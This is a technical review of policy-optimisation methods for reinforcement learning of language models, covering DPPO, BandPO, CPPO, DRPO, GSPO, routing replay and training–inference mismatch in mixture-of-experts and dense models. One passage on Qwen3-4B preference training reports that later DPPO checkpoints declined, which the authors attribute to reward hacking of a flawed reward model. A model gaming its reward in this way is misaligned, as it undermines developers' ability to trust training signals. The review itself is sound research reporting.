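The binary version is still a form of ratio clipping. As Yao and colleagues point out, it limits $|\rho_t - 1|$ to $\delta/\mu(y_t \mid s_t)$, so the permitted range is wider for rarer tokens. Qi and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.2 in their largest runs. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, DPPO at this setting never stops a fall in a token's probability earlier than PPO with a clip range of 0.2. It allows even the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 in their example, which is only 0.19. A version that uses KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.05, limits common tokens more tightly and stops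 the same fall at about 0.92.

The theory gives no guarantee at these settings either. With a divergence of 0.2 and the maximum response length of 16,384 tokens, the first penalty is about 21 million. The formulas give a reason to measure divergence, but the case for DPPO depends on experiments.

### Which updates cause collapse

For their stability tests, Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,460 mathematics questions that it could already solve, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 64 questions, and they updated the policy four times per batch. They used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with low precision, to make numerical problems easier to see.

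Without any limit on the policy's movement, the gap between the training and inference engines grew and performance collapsed, even at learning rates as low as about $10^{-6}$. DPPO kept the gap small and reached nearly perfect scores.

Stability also depended on which probabilities the policy's movement was measured from. Much open-source software recomputes the old policy's probabilities in the training engine and clips relative to those. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to the KL version of DPPO, training collapsed, though it had been stable without the change. They recommend using the probabilities from the inference engine that wrote the responses, which also reduces training computation by about 25% because nothing has to be recomputed.

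To find the harmful updates, Qi and colleagues started from the unstable method with no limit and blocked as few updates as possible. They prevented collapse by blocking only updates with a negative advantage on tokens whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more, which made up at most 0.5% of all updates. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed. They suggest that penalizing a token to which the model gives a high probability can damage the model's stored knowledge, but they did not test this explanation.

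This experiment is good evidence that a few large downward updates can ruin a run, but not that PPO's clipping allows them. If a probability falls by at least 0.5, its ratio is at most 0.5, well below PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8. Ordinary clipping would therefore block every update that Qi and colleagues blame for the collapse, provided it used the inference engine's probabilities. They ran GRPO with those probabilities and do not list it among the methods that collapsed in this test.

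### Results on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base

Qi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, on about 13,000 mathematics problems, splitting each batch into eight mini-batches. They compared DPPO with GRPO, which used clip ranges of 0.2 below and 0.27 above, and with CISPO, a method from the developers of the MiniMax-M1 model. CISPO keeps the gradient of every token and caps only the ratio that multiplies it, so it does not stop a token's probability from moving further.

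CISPO collapsed suddenly and completely. GRPO did not collapse, but it learned more slowly than DPPO and ended with lower scores on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems. In a repeat of the comparison with the post-trained version of the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO collapsed and DPPO remained stable.

Developers of mixture-of-experts models often use *routing replay*, which records the experts the inference engine chose and makes the training engine use the same ones. DPPO without replay outperformed GRPO and CISPO with replay, and adding replay improved DPPO further. DPPO also outperformed GRPO on a dense 8B model and on the 30B base model trained with LoRA.

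DPPO with a threshold of 0.2 was almost never stricter than the GRPO baseline, so its advantage in these runs must come mainly from restricting rare tokens less. The runs support the claim that PPO restricts rare tokens too much, but they provide little evidence about whether it restricts common tokens too little.

A policy with more freedom to change can still exploit a flawed reward. In a preference-training run with Qwen3-4B, DPPO reached a reward-model score of 51.3 at step 150, compared with 36.7 for GRPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to open-ended requests, was also higher, at 80.9% against 77.1%. DPPO's reward rose to 70.3 by step 450, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking and report the checkpoint from step 150.

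### Wider clip ranges: DAPO and BandPO

A simpler way to let the probabilities of rare tokens rise further is to raise the upper clip limit. DAPO raises it from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.2, a change known as *Clip-Higher*. This helps very rare tokens only slightly, since a token at 0.0001 can now rise to 0.000128 instead of 0.00012. For a token at 0.8, the new upper limit has no effect, because it would allow a probability above 1.

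Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, tested Clip-Higher on four models. Compared with GRPO, it raised the average score on three sets of competition problems by 2 to 3 points in models with 1.5, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but lowered it by 0.7 points in a 7B model. Their own method calculates a separate clip range for each token. For a token with probability $p$, the limits are the two values of $q$ that satisfy

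$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} = \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, a token with probability 0.08 can rise to about 0.19, whereas a clip range of 0.2 would stop it at 0.096. The left side of the equation is the same as DPPO's binary KL divergence, and both teams used a threshold of 0.05. BandPO and that version of DPPO therefore set the same limit, so Li and colleagues' results are a useful independent check on the DPPO experiments.

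BandPO beat Clip-Higher in all four models, by 0.8 to 3.1 points. In a 3B model, the policy's entropy settled at about 0.2 under BandPO, compared with 0.02 under GRPO. The 1.5B model collapsed around step 340 in repeated GRPO runs, so small models can collapse too.

Li and colleagues also provide the evidence on common tokens that the DPPO runs lack. They widened BandPO's limits for high-probability tokens to match Clip-Higher's and left the rest unchanged. Average scores fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points in all four models. The effect is modest, but it suggests that fixed clip ranges let the probabilities of common tokens change too much.

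The same paper concludes that smaller models need a more carefully chosen threshold. The best of three thresholds beat the other two by 1.6 and 1.7 points in the 3B model, and by 1.4 and 0.9 points in the 7B model. The difference between the models looks larger in relative terms because the 3B model's scores were less than half as high. The two models had also been trained differently beforehand, so these results are weak evidence that larger models tolerate rougher updates.

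### Limits that depend on position

Two papers from June 2026 criticise DPPO's limit. Both come from teams at Tencent and share authors with the DPPO paper, so they are not independent tests of DPPO's basic idea.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object that DPPO applies the same threshold to every token. A change near the start of a response affects everything that follows, whereas a change to the last token affects nothing else. Many small changes can also add up, even if each is within the limit. Their method, CPPO, multiplies each token's divergence by a weight $w_t$ that falls from 1 at the start of the response to 0.8 at the end. It then requires

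$$w_t D_t \le \min\Big(\delta,\ \delta + \sum_{j<t} w_j\,(\delta_b - D_j)\Big)$$

for updates that move further away from $\mu$. The budget $\delta_b$ is the average divergence that the earlier tokens may have before the limit tightens. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.15, $\delta_b$ is 0.02 and the weights are close to 1. If the first 100 tokens have an average divergence of 0.021, they have exceeded the budget by a total of 0.1, and the next token may move by only 0.05.

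Mao and colleagues compared the methods on four Qwen3 models. The table gives each method's best average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, in per cent.

| Method | 1.7B, post-trained | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B-A3B base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| CISPO | 28.82 | 11.87 | 29.58 | collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
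| CPPO | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

CISPO beat DPPO in the three smaller models but collapsed in the largest, a 30B model. This is consistent with larger models being harder to control, but the 30B model was also the only mixture-of-experts model and the only one with responses of up to 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000. CISPO can also collapse in small models, as it did in the stability test on a 1.5B model.

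CPPO's largest gain over DPPO, 5.6 points, came in the run with the longest responses, as its theory predicts. In a 1.7B model, randomly reassigning the thresholds to different positions lowered the score, so their order matters as well as their values. But CPPO's formal guarantee is also uninformative in practice, because its penalty is still about half a million with the settings in the example above and responses of 8,000 tokens.

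Dropping whole responses gave mixed results in the same comparison. With the 30B model, a rule based on the largest divergence in a response scored 20.27%, while one based on the average divergence scored 48.96%, about the same as DPPO. A single unusual token in a long response is enough to trigger the first rule, and the policy then learns nothing from the other tokens.

### Replacing the hard cut-off

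Yao and colleagues object that DPPO's hard cut-off, like PPO's clipping, does nothing to pull back a token that has moved too far. Their method, DRPO, instead multiplies the gradient by

$$1 \mp \frac{|\pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \mu(y_t \mid s_t)|}{\delta}$$

with a minus sign for updates that move away from $\mu$ and a plus sign for updates that return to it. The push away from $\mu$ weakens as the token approaches the threshold, disappears there and reverses beyond it.

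In six settings with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods. However, the paper reports a threshold $\delta$ of 12.5. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so with this threshold the multiplier would stay between 0.92 and 1.08 and the gradient would never reverse. The software may instead scale the penalty by 12.5, which would correspond to a plausible threshold of 1/12.5, or 0.08. If the software followed the printed formula, the correction to which the paper attributes the gain never took place.

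The paper's other results do not depend on this question. Training with no limit performed well in some settings but deteriorated in three of the six, including Qwen3-4B-Base, where accuracy fell from 25% to 17%. DPPO's best threshold for the 30B model was 0.15 with 16-bit arithmetic but 0.6 when both engines used 8-bit arithmetic. At that higher threshold, DPPO did about as well as DRPO. Qi and colleagues had found that DPPO performed similarly at thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20, but evidently a good threshold for one numerical format can be much too strict for another.

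DPPO may also get the direction of an update wrong. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy away from $\mu$. An update also changes the probabilities of other tokens, so the total divergence can fall even when the sampled token's probability moves further from its value under $\mu$. The paper proposes deriving the direction from the divergence itself.

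## Mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3's training collapses and GSPO

CISPO's collapses in the 30B comparisons happened in a mixture-of-experts model, and Alibaba's Qwen team had already reported severe instability in such models. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, published in July 2025, Zheng and colleagues wrote that GRPO often collapsed on very large models, often irreversibly. Resuming from an earlier checkpoint did not help, even when the team carefully retuned settings such as the clip range, allowed longer responses or switched prompts.

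The paper gives no model sizes, curves or counts for these runs, so readers cannot tell how common the collapses were or how old the checkpoints were. A checkpoint saved before the reward drops may already be damaged, because the gap between the training and inference engines can widen earlier.

Zheng and colleagues argue that larger models, sparser models and longer responses all require large batches to use the hardware fully. Developers then make several updates per batch, so the later updates rely on responses from an outdated version of the model, a problem called policy staleness. If this is right, size causes instability only indirectly, and a developer could avoid the staleness by making one update per batch, though the model would learn less from each response.

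### How experts change between updates

Suppose a layer of a mixture-of-experts model has four experts with scores of 2.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 0. The router uses the two experts with the highest scores and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If an update lowers the second score by 0.02, to 0.99, the third expert replaces the second and supplies about 27% of the layer's output.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much expert selection changes between updates in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 48 layers. After each update, about 10% of the experts used for the same response were different. A token's importance ratio therefore compares probabilities from two partly different networks, so it can swing widely for reasons unrelated to the token's advantage. These swings trigger clipping, which is meant to limit overly large policy updates.

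Some of the 10% may be numerical noise, because the Qwen team reports no comparison without an update. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then passed the same text through the training engine with the same parameters. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. A router that swaps one of its several experts counts fully in Ma and colleagues' 10% but only partly in the Qwen team's, so noise probably explains only some of the changes between updates.

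The noise is still considerable. When Ma and colleagues ran the same text through the training engine twice, the two sets of probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.00084. For the dense Qwen3-8B, the divergence between two different engines was only 0.00064.

### GSPO's ratio for whole responses

The Qwen team's remedy, *group sequence policy optimisation* (GSPO), keeps GRPO's advantages but replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response:

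$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \rho_{i,t}\Big)$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, so $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios $\rho_{i,t}$. Without the exponent $1/|y_i|$, a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate wildly, and responses of different lengths would need different clip ranges.

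Leaving out clipping, the gradients that one response contributes under the two methods are

$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

$$\text{GSPO:}\quad \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t s_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

GRPO gives each token its own weight, while GSPO gives all tokens in a response the same weight. Suppose a change of experts makes one token in a 1,000-token response ten times as likely and leaves the others alone. If the response was wrong, GRPO gives that token ten times the weight of its neighbours, because clipping doesn't cap the weight of tokens with a negative advantage. GSPO gives every token a weight of 1.0023.

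If the response was correct, GRPO clips the one token and trains on the other 999. GSPO drops the entire response, because 1.0023 exceeds its upper limit. Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's clip range to 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO's limits are so small because they apply to an average over the response's tokens. If each token's log-ratio fluctuated randomly by about 0.05, the average over 10,000 tokens would fluctuate by only about 0.0005.

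The team tested GSPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. Training remained stable, and at equal compute GSPO reached higher training rewards and better results on competition mathematics and programming than GRPO did. The GRPO run needed an extra technique, routing replay, to converge. The team says it also used GSPO to train the latest Qwen3 models, but the published curves come only from the 30B model.

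Models trained with GSPO improved more on the same data than models trained with GRPO, even though GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are very noisy. In the DPPO experiments, by contrast, clipping less helped, though blocking a tiny share of updates was enough to prevent a collapse. Together, these results suggest that which updates a method blocks seems to matter more than how many.

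The theoretical argument for GSPO is weaker than these results. Zheng and colleagues object that an importance ratio corrects for stale data only on average over many samples, while GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. The same objection applies to GSPO, because each whole response is also a single sample. The exponent in GSPO's ratio also removes most of the correction. If each of a response's 10,000 tokens becomes 1.0004 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 55 times as likely, but GSPO gives it a weight of only 1.0004.

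### Routing replay in two forms

*Routing replay* keeps GRPO's token ratios but holds the choice of experts constant. In the Qwen team's original form, now called R2, the training engine records which experts it uses to compute the old policy's probabilities, then uses the same experts during the updates on that batch. Both probabilities in a ratio therefore come from the same parts of the network. Zheng and colleagues note that this takes extra memory and communication and may limit what the model can learn.

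R2 does nothing about differences between the two engines. Ma and colleagues, from Peking University and Xiaomi, therefore proposed *rollout routing replay* (R3), the form used in the DPPO experiments, which takes the experts from the inference engine instead. The training engine still calculates their weights from its own router scores $z_e$:

$$g_e = \frac{\exp(z_e)}{\sum_{j \in S_{\text{infer}}} \exp(z_j)} \quad \text{for } e \in S_{\text{infer}}$$

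$S_{\text{infer}}$ is the set of recorded experts. The router can still learn because the scores remain part of the calculation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, R3 reduced the KL divergence between the engines from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the dense 8B model's value. This is good evidence that routing caused most of the extra mismatch, since nothing else in the model changed.

Ma and colleagues then trained on mathematics problems for 180 steps, with 2,048 responses per batch. They also tried *truncated importance sampling* (TIS), which weights each token by the ratio of the training engine's probability to the inference engine's, capped at 2. The table gives each run's best average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

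| Starting model and updates per batch | GRPO | GRPO with TIS | GSPO | GRPO with R3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned, 8 updates | 48.84, collapsed at step 120 | not tested | 66.76 | 68.05 |
| Fine-tuned, 1 update | 62.23, collapsed at step 60 | 66.24, collapsed at step 105 | not tested | 71.83 |
| Base, 1 update | 61.69, collapsed at step 105 | 69.22 | not tested | 70.73 |

No run with R3 collapsed. GSPO was stable even without R3, which supports the Qwen team's claim, and adding R3 raised its score to 69.00. In the GRPO run that collapsed at step 60, the engines' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. In the R3 runs, that share was usually below 0.01%.

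A mixture-of-experts model can collapse even when its responses are always fresh, which counts against staleness as the whole explanation. In the runs with one update per batch, where no response was stale, GRPO collapsed after 60 updates, compared with 960 in the run with eight updates per batch. The learning rate was three times as high with one update per batch, so the comparison doesn't show that this setting is worse.

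### Disagreement about R3

Replay is not always necessary. DPPO trained the same 30B architecture stably without it, and *Relax* (2026), a paper on an asynchronous training system, found the same reward curve for Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without R3, although R3 cut the mismatch by about 38%. R3 made each training step 32% slower in veRL, a widely used training framework, but only 1.9% slower in Relax. Ma and colleagues, who also used veRL, had claimed that R3 did not slow training.

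R3 also changes which experts each token trains. Suppose the inference engine used the first and third experts for a token, but the current router would choose the first and second. Under R3, the third expert gets a direct gradient from this token and the second does not. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can bias the gradient relative to the one the current router would produce. That alone does not make R3 harmful, because the current router's choice differs from the one that produced the response.

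Their alternative leaves the routing unchanged and drops the 8% of responses for which the two engines' use of experts differs most. For each layer, they compare how often each engine used each expert over the whole response. Opposite changes can cancel out in this score, as when one token switches from expert 3 to expert 5 and another does the reverse. Jin and colleagues combined this filter with TIS and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with 1, 4 or 16 updates per batch. The table gives the best accuracy on AIME 2025, in per cent.

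| Updates per batch | GRPO | GRPO with R3 | GRPO with TIS | GRPO with TIS and filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 48.7 | 62.9 | 67.2 |

GRPO got much worse with more updates per batch, as expected from the Qwen team's argument. However, the learning rate was the same in all three settings, so more updates also let the policy change more on each batch.

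TIS beat R3 in every row, the opposite of the result in Ma and colleagues' runs. This may be because Jin and colleagues generated responses in 8-bit arithmetic and trained in 16-bit. Replay makes both engines use the same experts, but the experts' outputs still differ slightly between engines. When the Qwen team compared R2 and R3, they also found that the better choice depends on the set-up.

In asynchronous training, GRPO without corrections collapsed after about 100 steps, and the model's responses shrank from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. R3 prevented the collapse in reward, but accuracy fell late in the run. The documentation of a training framework, *Miles v0.1* (2026), says R3 may have only a limited effect in asynchronous training, where the mismatch has many other causes.

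GSPO seems to lose less accuracy than GRPO when trained on old responses, even when both methods use R3. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), when the lag between generation and training rose from 1 to 8, the best accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 31.83% to 29.58% for GRPO, but only from 34.00% to 33.13% for GSPO. The paper cautions that these numbers do not establish a unique cause. *PR2* (2026) addresses staleness differently, by training a predictor of the router's future choices and replaying the predicted experts instead of the recorded ones.

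### The router-shift study

Replay forces the policy to use particular experts. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, leave the router free and reduce the weight of tokens whose routing has changed. Their method, *router-shift policy optimisation* (RSPO), multiplies a token's ratio by

$$\gamma_t = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\log r_{\text{new}}(e_{\ell,k}) - \log r_{\text{old}}(e_{\ell,k})\big|\Big)$$

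where $L$ is the number of layers, $K$ is the number of experts used in each layer, and $r$ is the router's probability for an expert that the old policy used. If the router's probabilities for all these experts halve, $\gamma_t$ is 0.5. A lower limit on $\gamma_t$ keeps tokens with large shifts from losing almost all their weight. Limits of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, but 0.2 slowed learning.

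In a 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with two updates per batch and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. GRPO's validation score dropped sharply between steps 200 and 500 and later recovered in part, so collapse in this model can be at least partly reversible. GRPO still finished with an average of 71.5 on five mathematics benchmarks, below the model's 74.2 before training. GSPO reached 76.4 and RSPO 77.1. The 0.7-point gap is too small to establish that RSPO is better, especially because four of the five benchmarks used a single answer per problem.

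The version published in 2026 adds tests on programming and reports that before every collapse, importance ratios became more volatile and clipping came in bursts. Both are useful warnings, though they could be symptoms of a problem that had started earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 385 million parameters, of which 85 million are used for each token. On an arithmetic game, GRPO collapsed even in a model this small, while GSPO remained stable.

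The team tried three simpler remedies on the small model: freezing the router, copying the old router's scores, and reusing the old policy's experts. None made training stable enough. Even with a frozen router, the choice of experts can change, because the router's inputs still change as the other layers learn. Reusing the old experts is essentially R2, which the Qwen team had found necessary for GRPO on its 30B model, so results from such a small model may not reliably show what a larger one needs.

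### Does GSPO need its importance weights?

The Qwen team attributes GSPO's stability to its ratio for whole responses, which both weights the gradient and decides which responses to clip. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these two roles by training Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO's clipping but without its weights. They refreshed the model that generated responses only every eight updates, so some responses were stale. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, so the researchers concluded that GSPO probably works because of its clipping, though they call these results preliminary.

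The overlap is not very surprising, because any response within this experiment's clip ranges of 0.0006 and 0.0008 had a weight between 0.9994 and 1.0008. Removing a factor so close to 1 could hardly change the result. The experiment still shows that GSPO can do without importance sampling, which undermines the theoretical argument for it. But both versions weighted all tokens in a response equally, so the experiment leaves open whether GSPO's advantage over GRPO comes from clipping whole responses or from no longer weighting tokens unequally.

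The router-shift study included GMPO, which averages the token ratios as GSPO does but clips individual tokens. GMPO's average score was also 76.4, so clipping whole responses may not be essential. This evidence is weak, because GMPO's clip range differed from GRPO's as well.

Yao and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the token weights from GRPO and leaving its clipping unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics. Performance was nearly identical without the weights, whereas training without clipping collapsed. But Qwen2.5-1.5B is a dense model, so changes of experts cannot make its token ratios swing, and they did not repeat the test on the 30B mixture-of-experts model.

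## Different probabilities in training and generation: Qwen's 30B experiments

Replaying the experts removed only about half of the mismatch between the training and inference engines in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and dense models have no experts to replay. The rest of the mismatch comes from small differences in how the two engines do arithmetic. In December 2025, the Qwen team proposed an explanation of why such differences can ruin a training run, and tested it in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

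### Where the differences come from

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the mismatch to two sources. The first is that the two engines use different *kernels*, or low-level routines, because inference engines rely on libraries built for fast generation that don't work in training. The second is the order in which a kernel adds numbers, which can change with the batch size because the software splits the work differently across the processor.

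The order matters because computers round after each addition. In bfloat16 (BF16), the usual 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But if the kernel adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds to 1.0078. Real kernels usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller, but they still round the results they pass to the next layer.

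Using different number formats in the two engines can widen the gap further. Some developers save time by generating in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) while training in BF16. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *AIS* that this combination can make training collapse on reasoning benchmarks.

Most tokens get nearly the same probability from both engines, but a few get very different ones. In one answer by the dense Qwen3-8B, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", its most likely next token. With the same parameters and text, the training engine's most likely token was a colon followed by a blank line, at 56%. In a dense 32-billion-parameter model, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that had a probability of 1 in the inference engine and 0 in the training engine.

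### The first-order approximation

The reward belongs to a whole response, but PPO and GRPO update the policy token by token. Zheng and colleagues asked when this is justified. Since the inference engine writes the responses, the average reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$ is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, R(x,y)\right]$$

where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is again the inference engine's version of the old policy. If each token's ratio is $1 + \delta_t$, the ratio of the whole response is

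$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \text{products of two or more } \delta\text{s}$$

When every $\delta_t$ is tiny, the products are negligible. Dropping them leaves the same sum over tokens as in DPPO's trust-region argument, and its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

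This approximation is the ordinary token-level update. It multiplies each token's term only by that token's own ratio, whereas the exact gradient uses the ratio of the whole response.

For a response of 1,000 tokens whose ratios are all 1.01, the true ratio is about 20,959 and the approximation gives 11. If the ratios are all 1.00001, both come to about 1.01. The approximation is much more accurate when the errors are in random directions than when they are all in the same direction. If each of the 1,000 ratios is 1% too high or too low at random, the approximation is usually within about 0.05 of the true value.

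Each token's ratio is the training–inference mismatch times policy staleness, so the approximation holds only when both factors are close to 1. Zheng and colleagues use this to explain why several known remedies work. Clipping limits staleness, R3 reduces the mismatch, and both forms of routing replay reduce the part of staleness that comes from changing experts. The derivation also implies that the mismatch factor is part of the correct update, although the original GRPO omits it.

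Li and Liu (2025) calculate that the bias of the token-level update can grow with the square of the response length. Correcting with the whole response's ratio would avoid the approximation, but they calculate that the variance of this exact correction can grow exponentially with length. If each token multiplies the variance by 1.001, the total factor is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 3,000 for 8,000.

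### MiniRL

To test their argument, Zheng and colleagues stripped the training method down to what the derivation requires. Their baseline, MiniRL, updates the policy with

$$\sum_t M_t\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\, \hat{A}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The advantage $\hat{A}$ is the reward minus the average reward of the responses to the same prompt, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The mask $M_t$ works like PPO's clipping and depends only on staleness, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, with limits of 0.8 and 1.27. The team also capped each token's weight at 5.

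The Qwen team started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long. To make the test harsh, the team used 8-bit arithmetic in the inference engine and BF16 in the training engine, which makes the mismatch large. Each update used 1,024 responses, 16 to each of 64 problems, and took five to six hours of processor time. The team measured accuracy on 90 competition problems, with 32 answers to each.

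With one update per batch, where no response is stale, MiniRL was the most stable and most accurate method. Without the correction for the mismatch, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. Dividing each response's update by its length, as GRPO does, lowered accuracy but left training stable. Zheng and colleagues regard these results as support for their derivation, since both changes break the approximation. But only removing the correction caused a collapse, so the derivation doesn't predict which departures from the correct update will make training collapse.

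The team then split larger batches into two, four or eight updates. With two and four updates, training collapsed early if they left out either clipping or routing replay. One form of routing replay, R2, reuses the experts chosen by the training engine, while another, R3, reuses those chosen by the inference engine. R2 did better with two updates, but R3 did better with four or eight. R2 could not keep training stable at high staleness, and its best accuracy before the collapse was slightly lower than R3's.

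Zheng and colleagues suggest that the reason is the first update on each batch. R2 changes nothing in that update, because it replays the experts that the training engine would choose anyway, while R3 makes the engine train a slightly different model from the one it would otherwise use. This distortion may outweigh the benefit of a smaller mismatch when there are few updates per batch, but keeping the ratios close to 1 matters more as the number of updates grows. The explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it separately.

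Stable runs reached similar peak accuracy whether they made one update per batch or several. In another experiment, three models fine-tuned on answers from different large models reached about the same final accuracy after long, stable training. Avoiding collapse therefore matters more than the choice among stable training recipes or starting models, at least for mathematics problems with checkable answers.

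### Why the two teams disagree about R3

In the runs with one update per batch, R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve accuracy, and it did not prevent collapse when the team left out the correction. In Ma and colleagues' runs, by contrast, training with R3 and no correction stayed stable and scored higher than training with truncated importance sampling.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Ma and colleagues trained for at most 180 steps, and they generated responses in 16-bit arithmetic, which creates a smaller mismatch. Jin and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, because they also generated in 8-bit arithmetic and found the correction more useful than R3. Neither team tested this directly by running the same experiment with both number formats.

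### Collapse in dense models

The problem also affects dense models. In September 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), then at ByteDance, described four failed GRPO runs on the dense Qwen3-14B-Base, which they were training to solve problems over several turns using tools. Each step used 1,024 responses and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The model learned steadily at first, but then the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed. The standard fixes did not help, and runs failed with either one or four updates per batch, so the team suspected the gap between the training and generation engines rather than the algorithm.

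Failed runs alone cannot confirm that suspicion, because a collapse can have many causes. The zero-mismatch study tested it by training models with *REINFORCE*, the plain policy gradient without PPO's clipping, using either the standard inference engine vLLM or VeXact, an engine built for the study. VeXact uses the training engine's own kernels and always adds numbers in the same order, so its probabilities match the training engine's to the last bit.

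With Qwen3-30B-A3B and vLLM, the training reward began to fall after step 280, dropping from 0.574 to 0.255, and the AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. This is the strongest evidence that mismatch can cause collapse by itself, because the two set-ups differed in nothing else. The dense Qwen3-1.7B was also much more stable with VeXact, which shows that mismatch can cause instability even in a small model without experts.

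GRPO's clipping did not protect the small model. When the researchers made four updates per batch on Qwen3-1.7B, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM they tried both common ways of getting the old policy's probabilities:

- In *recomputation*, the training engine calculates them again. The reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665.
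- In *bypass*, the training engine uses the probabilities that the inference engine recorded. The reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero.

Recomputation compares the current policy with probabilities other than those used to generate the responses. The researchers found that this shifts the contributions of tokens with positive and negative advantages by different amounts, so the errors don't average out. The KL divergence calculated from the recomputed ratios stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so a developer monitoring only KL would have had no warning.

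Bypass uses the right starting probabilities, but the gradient still comes from the training engine. During the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The absence of such tokens under VeXact is surprising because an update for one token also shifts the others and could push some the wrong way even with identical engines. The DPPO team had recommended using the inference engine's probabilities after finding recomputation unstable. The bypass run's results support this recommendation but show that, with ordinary clipping, those probabilities may not be enough.

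### Why the mismatch grows during training

Differences between kernels often grow during a run before it collapses. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, saw this in every algorithm that eventually collapsed. Near the end, one engine gave some tokens a probability close to 1 while the other gave them a probability close to 0, as in the example from Yao and colleagues. The mismatch remained limited in stable runs.

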